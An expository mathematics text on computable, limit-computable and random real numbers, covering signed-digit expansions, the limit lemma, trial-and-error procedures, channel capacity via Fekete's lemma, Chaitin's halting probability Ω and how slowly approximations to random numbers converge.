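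The powers of 2/3 add up to 2, so these sums range from −2 to 2. Those that begin with 1 cover the numbers from −2/3 to 2, and those that begin with 0 cover the numbers from −2 to 2/3. Any number from −2/3 to 2/3 can therefore begin with either digit. This means a program can get an approximation with an error of at most 2/3 and print 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the approximation is positive, the number is above −2/3, so 1 is a correct first digit, and the same reasoning works for 0. The program then subtracts that digit's contribution and repeats the procedure on a scale 2/3 as large. Every step ends, so one program can convert approximations of any number in this range into digits.

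Avigad and Brattka describe this as essentially a signed-digit representation. A more familiar version is binary with the digits −1, 0 and 1, in which 1/2 − 1/16 can be written as 1, 0, 0, −1. Allowing −1 as a digit removes the difficulty with x_p. A program prints 1 in the first place and then zeros while p runs. If p halts at step t, the program prints −1 or 1 in place t + 1, depending on p's output, and zeros after that. It never has to change a printed digit, because later digits can raise or lower the number.

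With signed digits, a number has many expansions. *Extensional constructive real analysis via locators* (2018) gives the example of π, whose decimal expansion usually begins 3.1415 but can also begin with 4 followed by the digits −8, −6, 1 and 5, since 4 − 0.8 − 0.06 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 3.1415. Turing thought this loss of uniqueness mattered little in theory, because many different machines compute the same number anyway. No single program can turn every signed-digit expansion back into ordinary digits, because combining it with the procedure above would give a universal converter.

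### The digits of an uncomputable limit

An uncomputable number fails all three equivalent conditions, so no program computes its digits. If the number is limit-computable, a program can still read provisional digits off each approximation. Suppose the computable sequence a_1, a_2, a_3, ... converges to x and all its terms lie between 0 and 1. At stage s, the program prints the first s binary digits of a_s. If a_s has two binary expansions, the program uses the one that ends in zeros.

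If x is irrational, each digit of the terms eventually stops changing. For any n, x lies strictly between two neighbouring multiples of 2^-n, and once the terms are closer to x than either multiple is, they have the same first n digits as x. Every fraction is computable, so this holds for all the uncomputable numbers that a program can approach. When the limit is computable, the digits may never settle. For example, if the terms alternate between 1/2 + 2^-s and 1/2 − 2^-s, the first digit changes at every stage, although the limit is 1/2.

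Conversely, if a program prints provisional digits and each one eventually stops changing, the fractions they form converge to the number with the final digits. Calude and colleagues use this to show that a number is limit-computable exactly when some program gets each of its digits right in the limit.

But no program can determine for every n when the n-th digit of an uncomputable number has become final. If one could, we could compute the number digit by digit by waiting until each digit was final and then reading it off. Particular digits may still be provable, and mathematicians have established some of the first bits of Ω, the probability that a program drawn by coin flips halts.

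### How often a digit can change

The number α, the sum of the weights 2^-i of all programs p_i that halt, has especially stable digits, since each changes at most once in the approximations q_s. The approximations only add weights not yet in the total, so there are no carries. If p_i halts, the i-th digit changes from 0 to 1 at stage i or the stage at which p_i halts, whichever is later. Otherwise it stays 0. In the invented example, the total went from 0.1 in binary to 0.1001, then 0.1011, and finally 0.10111. A 1 is therefore final, but someone who sees a 0 does not know whether it will change.

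The digits of a left-computable number (the limit of an increasing computable sequence of rationals) can change more often. Suppose that the approximations rise from 0 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8:

| Approximation | First three digits | Changes so far in digits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/8 | 001 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2/8 | 010 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3/8 | 011 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4/8 | 100 | 1, 2, 4 |
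| 5/8 | 101 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 6/8 | 110 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 7/8 | 111 | 1, 3, 7 |

In general, the n-th digit can change up to 2^n − 1 times. The first n digits, read as a whole number, can take 2^n values. In an increasing sequence this number never falls, so it changes at most 2^n − 1 times, and the n-th digit can change only when it does. The digit reaches this maximum if the number rises from 0 to 2^n − 1 one unit at a time, because the digit then changes at every step. Even then, the limit can be uncomputable. For instance, after reaching 7/8, the sequence can continue with 7/8 + q_s/8, which leaves the first three digits unchanged and converges to 7/8 + α/8.

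A 1 can turn back into a 0 here, but only if an earlier digit changes from 0 to 1 at the same time, since otherwise the approximation would decrease. Calude and colleagues report a theorem that the numbers between 0 and 1 with this property are exactly the left-computable ones. They also note that a program can list the places where α has a 1, but for some left-computable numbers no program can do this.

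One such number is 1/3 plus the sum of 4^-i over all programs p_i that halt. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101..., so each program p_i has its own pair of digits, 2i − 1 and 2i. The pair is 01 if p_i never halts and 10 if it does, because adding 4^-i puts another 1 in place 2i, which carries. So digit 2i is 1 exactly if p_i never halts. If a program could list the places with a 1, we could run it alongside a dovetailed search for programs that halt. For every p_i, either 2i would appear in the list or the search would find p_i, and this would solve the halting problem.

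The bound of 2^n − 1 is easy to compute, but an observer can rarely use it to tell that a digit is final. If the third digit has changed four times, up to three more changes are possible, and they may come after any number of stages or not at all. The observer would know that the digit is final only after the seventh change. If the approximations can fall as well as rise, no such bound holds, because they can cross 1/2 any finite number of times before they settle.

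### Why a program for the first n digits does not help

For any real number and any n, some program contains the first n digits and prints them. This does not make the number computable, and neither does a program that prints a single close fraction.

In the invented example, p_2 and p_5 are still running at stage 10, so the first five digits of α could be 10110, 10111, 11110 or 11111. We can write four one-line programs, one for each string, and one of them is certain to be correct. But to know which one, we have to know whether p_2 and p_5 halt, which is the information we wanted from the program. For √2, by contrast, a single short program can compute any number of digits without storing any of them in advance.

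## Which real numbers can be approached, and from which side

Programs can print fractions that converge to √2 and to α, the sum of 2^-i over all programs p_i that halt. The two numbers differ in which comparisons with fractions a program can confirm. A program confirms "x is above q" if, given any fraction q, it halts when x is above q and runs forever otherwise. Confirming "x is below q" is defined the same way.

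For a computable number such as √2, programs can confirm both, by waiting until an approximation is farther from q than its possible error.

A program can confirm only that α is above a given number q, not that it is below. It computes the running totals until one exceeds q, and since the totals never fall, α exceeds q too. In the invented example, the total reaches 0.6875 at stage 10, which confirms that α is above 0.6. But someone who sees only the totals can never rule out that α is above 0.9, because p_2 might still halt.

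The same method works for every left-computable number. Conversely, if a program can confirm "x is above q" for every fraction q below x, then x is left-computable. We can dovetail the program on all fractions and print the largest one confirmed so far. The printed fractions never decrease, and they converge to x because the program eventually confirms every fraction below x.

A number is right-computable if it is the limit of a decreasing computable sequence of rationals. One example is 1 − α, the total weight of the programs that never halt.

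| Type of number | Can a program confirm "x is above q"? | Can a program confirm "x is below q"? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | yes | yes | √2 |
| Left-computable but not computable | yes | no | α |
| Right-computable but not computable | no | yes | 1 − α |
| Limit-computable, but neither left- nor right-computable | no | no | α − β, for a suitable left-computable β |

The last row relies on a theorem in *A note on the differences of computably enumerable reals* (Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye, 2017). For every left-computable number that is not computable, there is another left-computable number such that their difference is neither left- nor right-computable. A program may still confirm some comparisons about such a number, such as that it is below 2 if we know it lies between 0 and 1. But no program can do this for every q below the number, or for every q above it.

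### Approaching a number from both sides

If a number x is both left- and right-computable, it is computable. Boche, Böck and Deppe (2020) prove this in *On Effective Convergence in Fekete's Lemma and Related Combinatorial Problems*, using the method that worked for nested intervals. The algorithm computes an increasing and a decreasing sequence that both converge to x until their terms are less than 2^-n apart, then returns the lower term. Neither sequence needs a known rate of convergence, because the gap between them bounds the error.

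Conversely, every computable number is both left- and right-computable. If b_n is within 2^-n of x, then b_n − 2^-n is a lower bound and b_n + 2^-n is an upper bound. Taking the largest lower bound so far at each step gives a sequence that approaches x from below, and taking the smallest upper bound so far gives one that approaches x from above.

An uncomputable number can therefore be left-computable or right-computable, but not both. No program can confirm "α is below q" whenever it is true, because if one could, α would be right-computable and hence computable.

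### Fekete's lemma and the capacity of a channel

Limits that a program can approach from only one side also occur in ordinary mathematics. A sequence a_1, a_2, a_3, ... is superadditive if a_(n+m) is always at least a_n + a_m. By Fekete's lemma, a_n/n then converges to its least upper bound, or tends to infinity if it has no upper bound.

Information theorists use the lemma to study noisy channels. Let M_n be the largest number of messages a sender can choose from and still transmit the chosen one without risk of error in n uses of the channel. A sender can transmit one of M_n messages with the first n uses and one of M_m messages with the next m, so M_(n+m) is at least M_n × M_m. The logarithms are therefore superadditive. By Fekete's lemma, log2(M_n)/n converges to the channel's zero-error capacity, which measures how many bits each use can carry without error.

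If a program can compute the terms a_n, then the limit of a_n/n is left-computable, because every a_n/n is a lower bound for it. Boche and colleagues show that every left-computable number is a limit of this kind. Take an increasing computable sequence r_n that converges to the number, and let a_n = n × r_n. This is superadditive, because

(n + m) × r_(n+m) = n × r_(n+m) + m × r_(n+m) ≥ n × r_n + m × r_m.

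If r_n is the running total of the programs that halt, then a_n/n converges to α. So Fekete's lemma can prove that a limit exists even when no program can compute it.

Information theorists often determine a capacity another way, by finding codes that achieve certain rates, which gives lower bounds, and proving a "converse", which gives upper bounds. If programs can compute both sequences of bounds and both converge to the capacity, then the capacity is computable. One can prove that the limit exists from Fekete's lemma, without a converse, but the lemma provides no upper bounds. In a 2008 lecture, Rudolf Ahlswede asked whether one could at least prove a computable rate of convergence for capacities known only as limits over ever longer messages. Fekete's lemma alone cannot establish this. Boche's group proved that, for sequences a_n without negative terms, a_n/n converges at a computable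 rate whenever its limit is computable, but that no general method finds the rate.

The group also describes a channel whose capacity is right-computable but not computable. The sender and receiver know that they are using one of infinitely many channels V_1, V_2, V_3, ..., but not which one. If only the first K channels are possible, a program can compute the capacity. As K grows, this capacity never rises, and it converges to the capacity for the whole list. Let M(n) be the largest number of messages that n uses can carry if the sender accepts a certain small risk of error. Then log2(M(n))/n never exceeds the capacity for the whole list and converges to it. If a program could compute M(n) for every n, that capacity would also be left-computable, and hence computable. So no program can do this, although there are only finitely many codes to compare for each n.

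Sometimes a standard numerical method approaches a number from the wrong side, as in an example from *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2026). Suppose we know the values of a function on the edge of a disk and want to extend it to the inside with the least Dirichlet energy, a measure of how steep the function is overall. For some computable edge values, the least energy is left-computable but not computable, so no decreasing computable sequence converges to it. Yet most numerical methods for this problem improve a candidate function step by step, so that its energy decreases towards the minimum.

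### Differences of left-computable numbers

The sum of two left-computable numbers is left-computable, since we can add their sequences term by term. Their difference need not be, because subtracting one increasing sequence from another gives a sequence that can rise and fall. For instance, 0 and α are left-computable, but 0 − α is not.

For example, suppose we change the running total so that odd-numbered programs add their weight when they halt and even-numbered programs subtract theirs. With the invented halting times, the total rises to 0.5 at stage 3, falls to 0.4375 at stage 5, and rises to 0.5625 at stage 10 and 0.59375 at stage 1,000,000. Program p_2 is still running and would lower the total by 1/4 if it halted, so a watcher can't rely on the total as either a lower or an upper bound.

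Another sequence might still approach the same number from one side. For example, if every even-numbered program were a copy of the odd-numbered program before it, the i-th pair would add 2^-(2i−1) − 2^-2i = 2^-2i if it halted, so the limit would be left-computable.

The differences of left-computable numbers are exactly the limits of computable sequences of rationals that move a finite total distance. The running totals of such a sequence's rises and falls are each computable, increasing and bounded, so they converge to left-computable numbers. The sequence's limit is its first term plus the total rise minus the total fall. Conversely, if two computable increasing sequences of rationals converge, the difference between them moves a finite total distance, because it moves no farther than the two sequences combined.

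A convergent sequence can also move an infinite total distance. The partial sums of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... converge to the natural logarithm of 2, but the sizes of the steps add up to infinity. This limit is computable, so another computable sequence converges to it while moving only a finite distance. But for some limit-computable numbers, every computable sequence that converges to them moves an infinite distance. The limit lemma gives a way to construct such a number.

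### Trial and error and the limit lemma

A procedure can also converge to a yes-or-no answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied decision procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. Given a whole number, such a procedure prints a finite sequence of "yes" or "no" answers, and the last one is correct, though the user may never know that it is the last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same year.

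For example, a procedure can answer "no" when asked whether p_i halts, then change to "yes" if it does. Such procedures can also search for the shortest program that gives the right outputs for a finite list of inputs, a problem Schubert discusses in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*. The procedure starts with a program that stores the right outputs, dovetails all shorter programs, and switches whenever a shorter one gives the right outputs. It eventually settles on the shortest program, but there is generally no way to tell when, because a shorter one may still be running. According to Schubert, Gold saw the related search for a function that fits the data as a model of inductive thought.

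The limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959, states that a trial-and-error procedure can answer a yes-or-no question for every whole number n if and only if a machine with a halting oracle can compute the answers. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of the form "does this program halt?".

Suppose first that we have a trial-and-error procedure. For each stage s in turn, the machine uses the oracle to check whether the answer ever changes after stage s. This is a halting question, because a program can search for a later change and halt if it finds one. The procedure changes its answer only finitely often, so the oracle eventually returns "no", and the answer at that stage is the final one.

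Now suppose that we have a machine with a halting oracle. A program without an oracle can imitate it by trial and error:

1. At stage s, run the first s programs for s steps and record which of them halt.
2. Run the machine for s steps. Whenever it consults the oracle about a program, answer "yes" if that program is on the record and "no" otherwise.
3. If the machine produces an answer, print it. Otherwise, print "no".

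The machine makes only finitely many queries to the real oracle before it stops. From some stage on, the record gives the correct answers to all these queries and s is large enough for the machine to finish, so the printed answer is correct and no longer changes.

*Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* attributes a corresponding result for real numbers to Ho. A number is the limit of a computable sequence of rationals exactly if a machine with a halting oracle can produce a fraction within 2^-n of it for every n. Given a computable sequence a_1, a_2, a_3, ... that converges to x, the machine uses the oracle to check each stage s until it finds one where no later term is more than 2^-n away from a_s. That a_s is within 2^-n of x. In the invented example, with an allowed error of 1/64, stage 10 fails because the total later rises by 1/32. Stage 1,000,000 passes, so the machine returns 0.71875.

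For the other direction, suppose the machine can approximate x. Then some machine with the same oracle can compute x's binary digits, by the same argument as for ordinary programs. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can therefore make repeated guesses at each digit that eventually settle on the right value. The fractions formed by these guesses converge to x.

The stages that the machine finds also give a modulus of convergence, so a halting oracle is enough to compute one for any convergent computable sequence.

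We can now construct a limit-computable number that is not a difference of left-computable numbers. For any program that prints fractions and any whole number N, the least upper bound of −N and all the printed fractions that are at most N is a left-computable number. Every left-computable number arises this way. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate each of them, because it can determine, for any fraction q, whether the program ever prints a fraction that is above q and at most N. The machine can therefore approximate every number on a list d_1, d_2, d_3, ... of all the differences of left-computable numbers.

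The machine starts with the interval from 0 to 1. In round k, it approximates d_k closely enough to find an outer third of the current interval that does not contain d_k, and keeps that third. The number in all these intervals differs from every d_k. The machine can approximate this number, so the number is limit-computable.

### Limits on the number of mind changes

Limiting how many times a procedure may change its answer gives levels between computing the answer and merely converging to it. A procedure that never changes its answer computes it. One change is enough for the question of whether p_i halts. Two are enough for the question of whether exactly one of p_i and p_j halts. The procedure starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one of them halts, and changes back if the other does too. Putnam showed that a fixed bound is enough for exactly the questions we can build with "and", "or"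 and "not" from questions of the form "does this search ever succeed?".

Putnam applied this to logic. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* recounts that every satisfiable sentence of first-order predicate logic is true under some interpretation of its predicates over the whole numbers. Computable predicates don't always suffice, but Putnam proved that predicates with a fixed bound on mind changes do.

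Allowing one more change always makes more questions answerable. Let P_1, P_2, P_3, ... be a list of all procedures, where anything a procedure prints after its k-th change is ignored. Question n is whether the last answer that P_n gives on input n is "no". A procedure can answer it by saying "no" until P_n gives its first answer, and from then on saying the opposite of P_n's current answer. This takes at most k + 1 changes. No procedure with at most k changes can answer all these questions, because each P_n gets question n wrong.

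The bound on the number of changes can also depend on n. For example, a program can guess whether an odd number of the programs p_1 to p_n halt by running them and changing its answer each time one halts, which happens at most n times. If a program can compute a bound b(n), a machine with a halting oracle can write down all its questions in advance, asking whether the answer changes at least once, at least twice, and so on up to b(n) times. Without a computable bound, the machine needs each reply to determine whether to ask another question. The digits of a left-computable number have a computable bound, since the n-th binary digit changes at most 2^n − 1 times.

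Other limit-computable answers have no computable bound on the number of changes. We can construct some by pairing every procedure with every program that might compute a bound, and numbering the pairs. For pair n, the answer is "no" until the program halts on input n and prints a number k. From then on, we contradict the procedure as before, ignoring anything it prints after its k-th change. Each answer changes only finitely many times, but no procedure with a computable bound on its changes gives the same final answers.

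### A number that no computable sequence approaches

The counting argument shows that almost all real numbers are not limit-computable, but it does not give an example. To define one, let f_1, f_2, f_3, ... be a list of all programs that take a positive whole number as input. Let τ be the sum of 2^-i over all i for which f_i halts on every input.

It can be harder to establish whether a program halts on every input than whether it halts on one. For example, a program might take a number m and search for two primes above m that differ by 2. It halts on every input if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. Running the program can't settle this, because the next search may never end even after a million have succeeded, and a search that has already run for a long time may still succeed.

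Trial and error cannot settle this question for all programs, because every trial-and-error procedure G fails on some program h. On input m, h computes G's outputs about h itself at stages m + 1, m + 2 and so on, and halts at the first "no". (The program h can use its own text in the same way as r* in the proof about converters.) If h halts on every input, then G outputs "no" at arbitrarily late stages, so it never settles on "yes". If h fails to halt on some input m, then G outputs "yes" at every stage after m, so it settles on "yes" although the correct answer is "no".

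It follows that no computable sequence converges to τ. Infinitely many programs halt on every input and infinitely many do not, so the binary expansion of τ does not end in an infinite run of zeros or of ones. If a computable sequence converged to τ, each binary digit of its terms would therefore eventually stop changing. The i-th digit would settle on 1 exactly if f_i halts on every input, which would give a trial-and-error procedure for deciding which programs do.

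We can still reach τ with two nested limits. Let τ_(k,s) be the sum of 2^-i over all i ≤ s such that f_i halts on every input from 1 to k within s steps. A program can compute this fraction for any k and s. If we keep k fixed and let s grow, τ_(k,s) rises to the sum of 2^-i over all i such that f_i halts on inputs 1 to k. If we then let k grow, this sum falls to τ, because every f_i that doesn't halt on some input eventually drops out.

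Combining the two limits by setting k = s does not work. A program that counts up to its input and then halts will halt on every input, but it takes more than s steps on input s. It therefore never halts on all the inputs 1 to s within s steps, and its weight would never enter the sum. Taking the limits in the opposite order also leaves this program out, because for any fixed s it takes more than s steps on large inputs.

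The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by this kind of nesting. A program halts if there is a step at which it stops. It halts on every input if, for every input, there is a step at which it stops. The second statement has one more alternation between "for all" and "there is". Xizhong Zheng and Klaus Weihrauch ranked real numbers in a similar way, using least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds of computable families of fractions:

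| Level | Form of the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 (left-computable) | least upper bound | α |
| Π1 (right-computable) | greatest lower bound | 1 − α |
| Σ2 | least upper bound of greatest lower bounds | 1 − τ |
| Π2 | greatest lower bound of least upper bounds | τ |

The computable numbers are those in both Σ1 and Π1, and the limit-computable numbers, or Δ2, are those in both Σ2 and Π2. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) showed that repeating Gold's limit operation generates every level of the arithmetical hierarchy above the first.

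Numbers from the third level also occur outside logic. *Growth-type invariants for Z^d subshifts of finite type* (2009) studies colourings of a grid that obey a finite list of local rules, such as a ban on two adjacent red cells. The entropy dimension of such a system measures how fast the number of permitted patterns grows with the size of the block. The level Π3 consists of the greatest lower bounds of Σ2 numbers given by one computable family of fractions. In three dimensions, every Π3 number from 0 to 3 is the entropy dimension of some such system. A finite list of colouring rules can therefore determine a number that no computable sequence of fractions approaches.

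## The halting probability Ω and how slowly approximations must converge

Some left-computable numbers are much harder to approach than others. The hardest are the halting probabilities, written Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced in 1975.

### Programs drawn by coin flips

Suppose a machine reads its program one bit at a time, and each bit comes from the toss of a fair coin. Ω is the probability that the machine eventually halts. The machine has to recognise where a program ends, so we require it to be prefix-free, which means that no halting program is the beginning of another halting program. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, so

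Ω = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. If the machine were not prefix-free, all 2^n strings of n bits could be halting programs, and every length could add 1 to the sum. The machine must also be universal. Here this means that it can imitate any other prefix-free machine using programs that are longer by at most a fixed number of bits. Each universal machine has its own Ω.

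We can approximate Ω from below in the same way as α. Let Ω_s be the total weight of the programs of up to s bits that halt within s steps. For an invented example, suppose that only five programs halt:

| Stage | Program that halts | Its weight | Total in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 01 | 1/4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1100 | 1/16 | 0.0101 |
| 9 | 100 | 1/8 | 0.0111 |
| 500 | 1101 | 1/16 | 0.1000 |
| 700 | 11100 | 1/32 | 0.10001 |

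The program that halts at stage 500 changes all of the first four digits. This never happens with α, where each program has its own digit.

### What the first n bits settle

Someone who knew the first n bits of Ω could determine which programs of up to n bits halt:

1. Read the n bits as a fraction w.
2. Compute Ω_1, Ω_2, Ω_3, ... until a total is at least w.
3. Conclude that every program of up to n bits that has not halted by then never will.

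The search ends because Ω is irrational and therefore strictly above w. If a program of up to n bits halted later, it would add at least 2^-n, so Ω would be at least w + 2^-n and its first n bits would be different. In the example, someone who knows that Ω begins with 0.100 waits until stage 500. The program 101 is still running then, and it can never halt, because halting would raise the total to at least 0.101.

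Charles Bennett wrote that the first few thousand digits of Ω contain the answers to more mathematical questions than anyone could write down in the universe. For instance, if an n-bit program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the first n bits of Ω are enough to settle the conjecture. But Calude points out that the time needed to extract the answers grows faster than any computable function of n.

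The first n digits of α contain far less information. They show which of the first n programs halt, but we can work this out from just the number that halt, by running them all until that many have stopped. *On the existence of a new family of Diophantine equations for Ω* credits Chaitin with this observation. The count takes about log2 n bits, so 20 bits are enough to compute the first million digits of α, whereas the digits of Ω can't be compressed in this way.

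### Why the bits are random

Martin-Löf's definition of randomness requires that a number have no special regularity that a program could detect. The definition does not involve chance, so it can apply to Ω, whose digits are all fixed once we choose the machine. A Martin-Löf test is a program that, for each k, lists intervals with a total length of at most 2^-k. A number fails the test if, for every k, it lies in one of the intervals listed for k, and it is random if it passes every test. For example, one test lists, for each k, the intervals of numbers with a 0 in each of the first k odd binary places. The number 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, fails this test. Every computable number is non-random, because a program can list ever smaller intervals around it.

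Ω is random because its digits cannot be compressed. Suppose a program of k bits prints the first n bits of Ω. We can extend it so that it uses these bits to find all halting programs of up to n bits, collects their outputs, and prints a string not among them. No program of up to n bits prints that string, so the extended program has more than n bits. The extension has a fixed length of c bits, so k is greater than n − c. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin wrote out the extension for a machine of his own and found that c is 1,883.

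If a number fails a test, its digits can be compressed. We cut the intervals listed for 2k into pieces, each consisting of all numbers that begin with a particular string of m bits. Each piece has length 2^-m, and we assign its string a program of only m − k bits. The weights of these programs add up to at most 2^k × 2^-2k = 2^-k for each k, and to at most 1 for all k together. By a theorem of Leon Kraft and Chaitin, a prefix-free machine with programs of these lengths therefore exists. The universal machine can imitate it using a fixed number of extra bits. So for every k, the number has a beginning that we can shorten by k bits minus that fixed number. Ω does not have such a beginning for every k, so it passes every test.

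The converse also holds. As Calude reports, every random left-computable number between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of some universal machine.

### The first 64 bits of one Ω

Mathematicians can still compute finitely many bits of a particular Ω. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu found the first 64 bits for a machine based on one of Chaitin's. Its programs are made up of 7-bit characters and have a halt instruction followed by any input data.

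The group first solved the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits, or 12 characters. They ran each for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt. This was feasible because such short programs can do very little. The shortest program they knew of that halts after more than 100 steps has 399 bits. About 3.2 million programs of up to 84 bits halt, and their weights add up to a lower bound on Ω.

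A lower bound does not determine the digits, since many long programs together could change an early 0 to a 1. The group therefore bounded the total weight of all longer programs, each of which extends one of about 400 million possible beginnings. Of the 128 patterns of 7 bits, at most 47 can be the next character of the instructions and only 2 can be the next character of the data. So the total weight of the possible programs shrinks geometrically with their length, and those longer than 84 bits add less than 2^-68 in total. Adding that much to the lower bound could cause a carry no further back than the 65th bit, so the first 64 are exact.

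In an earlier attempt, Calude and colleagues had used a machine that could imitate every other machine, but not with only a fixed increase in program length. Chaitin pointed out that its halting probability was therefore not an Ω. Calude and colleagues describe their method as essentially impossible to scale up, because it requires a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever.

### How many bits a theory can prove

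Chaitin proved that the usual axioms of mathematics can determine only finitely many bits of any Ω, provided everything they prove about arithmetic is true. If they determined infinitely many, a program could go through all proofs and list infinitely many positions in Ω with their correct bits. For each k, the numbers that agree with the first k bits on this list form a set of total length 2^-k. Ω would belong to all these sets and so would fail a Martin-Löf test.

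The same is true of any other theory whose proofs a program can check. For one particular machine, Chaitin showed that a theory can determine at most 15,328 bits more than the length of the shortest program that generates its theorems. No program can compute that length in general.

How many bits of a halting probability the axioms can determine depends on the machine used to define it. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which the usual axioms cannot determine any bit of Ω. Calude later proved that every random left-computable number between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of a machine for which the axioms determine only the initial run of 1s. If the number lies between 3/4 and 7/8, for example, they determine the first two bits, because running programs until the total probability of those that have halted exceeds 3/4 proves that both bits are 1. The Ω whose first 64 bits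 we know is also the halting probability of such a machine, and the axioms could not prove all 64 bits from that definition.

### Information limits speed

Cristian Calude and Peter Hertling used the incompressibility of random numbers to show how slowly their approximations must converge. They proved that if a computable sequence of rationals b_1, b_2, b_3, ... converges to a random number β, then for any constant d, the error of b_i is greater than 2^(d−i) for all but finitely many i.

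Suppose the error of b_i were at most 2^(d−i). Then b_i would determine the first i bits of β up to a fixed number of possibilities. But we can compute b_i from i, which takes only about log2 i bits to write down. A program not much longer than log2 i bits could therefore compute the first i bits of β, and since β is random, this can happen for only finitely many i. The same reasoning shows that b_i can have at most log2 i correct bits of β, apart from smaller terms, however much computation we use.

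The totals Ω_s converge far more slowly than this. As with α, their convergence depends on programs that halt very late, and the delay, like the busy beaver function, eventually exceeds any computable function of n.

Late halting causes this delay only because a program's weight doesn't depend on when it halts. Calude gives the example of the sum of 2^-i/t_i over all programs p_i that halt, where t_i is the running time of p_i. This sum is computable. To approximate it to within 2^-n, we can run the first n + 1 programs for 2^(n+1) steps and ignore the rest, because programs that halt later add very little.

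Suppose a computable sequence a_i converges to a computable number and a computable sequence b_i converges to an uncomputable one. Then for any constant c, the error of b_i is more than c times that of a_i for infinitely many i. This need not hold for all sufficiently large i, because b_i may occasionally come very close to its limit.

### Errors compared

Solovay proposed comparing left-computable numbers by the errors of their increasing approximations. A number x is no harder to approximate than y if, for suitable increasing computable sequences, the error for x is always at most a constant times the error for y. The computable numbers are at the bottom of this ranking. Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman proved that the random numbers are at the top, whichever increasing computable sequences we choose.

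The proof turns a slow approximation into a Martin-Löf test. Let x_s increase to x and y_s increase to y, and fix k. Whenever y_s lies outside the intervals listed so far, we list a new one that starts at y_s and has length 2^-k times the amount x_s has risen since we listed the previous one. The total length of the intervals is at most 2^-k times the total rise of x_s. If y is random, then for some k it lies in none of the intervals, so y_s must eventually pass the end of each one. For that k, each rise in x_s is therefore followed by a rise in y_s at least 2^-k times as large, so the error of x_s is at most 2^k times the error of y_s.

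Rodney Downey, Denis Hirschfeldt and André Nies proved a sharper result for non-random numbers, as Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye report. If x is left-computable but not random, and y is left-computable and random, then

(x − x_s)/(y − y_s) → 0

for all increasing computable sequences x_s and y_s that converge to x and y. For instance, the error of the running total for α eventually becomes less than a millionth of the error of Ω_s. This remains true if the second sequence skips ahead and uses Ω_t with t = 2^s, or any other computable function of s.

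If x and y are both random, the ratio converges to a positive number. *Differences of halting probabilities* (2016) shows that this number depends only on x and y, not on the sequences that approximate them. When x and y are both Ω, we can use the totals Ω_s for both, and the ratio of errors is always 1. The ratio must therefore also tend to 1 when we compare Ω_s with a sequence that skips ahead on a computable schedule. So the fraction of the remaining error that each skip removes tends to 0, however long the skips are.

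Sequences that both rise and fall are harder to compare. In *Extending the Limit Theorem of Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye to all reals* (2024), Ivan Titov extended the limit theorem beyond left-computable numbers, using nondecreasing functions that turn lower bounds on one number into approximations of another. He conjectured a similar result for Xizhong Zheng and Robert Rettinger's ranking of all limit-computable numbers. In *S2a-reducibility and differentiation in Martin-Löf random reals* (2026), Sirotenko and Titov refuted the conjecture by constructing a random number for which the corresponding ratio oscillates forever.

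### Sequences that catch up infinitely often

Some uncomputable numbers have approximations that are occasionally as accurate as those of a computable number. Hertling, Hölzl and Janicki (2023), in *Regainingly approximable numbers and sets*, call a number regainingly approximable if some nondecreasing computable sequence of rationals converges to it and, for infinitely many n, the n-th term is less than 2^-n from the limit.

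We can build an uncomputable example, μ, by changing the weights in the sum for α. We start with the usual weights, 1/2 for p_1, 1/4 for p_2 and so on. When p_i halts at stage s, we add its current weight to the total. We then assign new weights to all later programs on the list that are still running, using successive powers of 1/2 that are all smaller than 2^-s and smaller than any weight already added.

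With the invented halting times for p_1 to p_5 from before, the total for μ develops as follows:

| Stage s | Event | Still missing after this stage | Is this less than 2^-s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p_1 halts and adds 1/2 | 1/64 + 1/32 + 1/2048 | yes |
| 5 | p_4 halts and adds 1/64 | 1/32 + 1/2048 | no |
| 10 | p_3 halts and adds 1/32 | 1/2048 | yes |
| 1,000,000 | p_5 halts and adds 1/2048 | 0 | yes |

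In general, the total catches up whenever a program halts and no program before it on the list halts later. All further additions are then distinct powers of 1/2 below 2^-s, so they sum to less than 2^-s. This happens infinitely often because, after any stage, some programs have yet to halt but eventually will, and when the first of these on the list halts, no program before it can halt later. μ is uncomputable because its digits would let us determine, one program after another, which programs halt.

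At stage 10 the total is accurate to within 1/1024, but an observer cannot know this, because the program p_2 is still running and would add 1/16 if it halted. A program can confirm that a stage has not caught up by finding a later term that exceeds that stage's term by too much. If it could also recognise the stages that have caught up, it could wait for such a stage after stage n and return its term, so the number would be computable. Hertling and colleagues prove that, for an uncomputable number, no program can even give, for every n, a stage by which n catch-ups have occurred.

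Regainingly approximable numbers are not random, because the n-th term of the approximation contains too much information about the limit whenever it is within 2^-n of it. Between those values of n, the digits can still be hard to compress. For some of these numbers, there are infinitely many initial segments that can be output only by programs longer than the segment itself.

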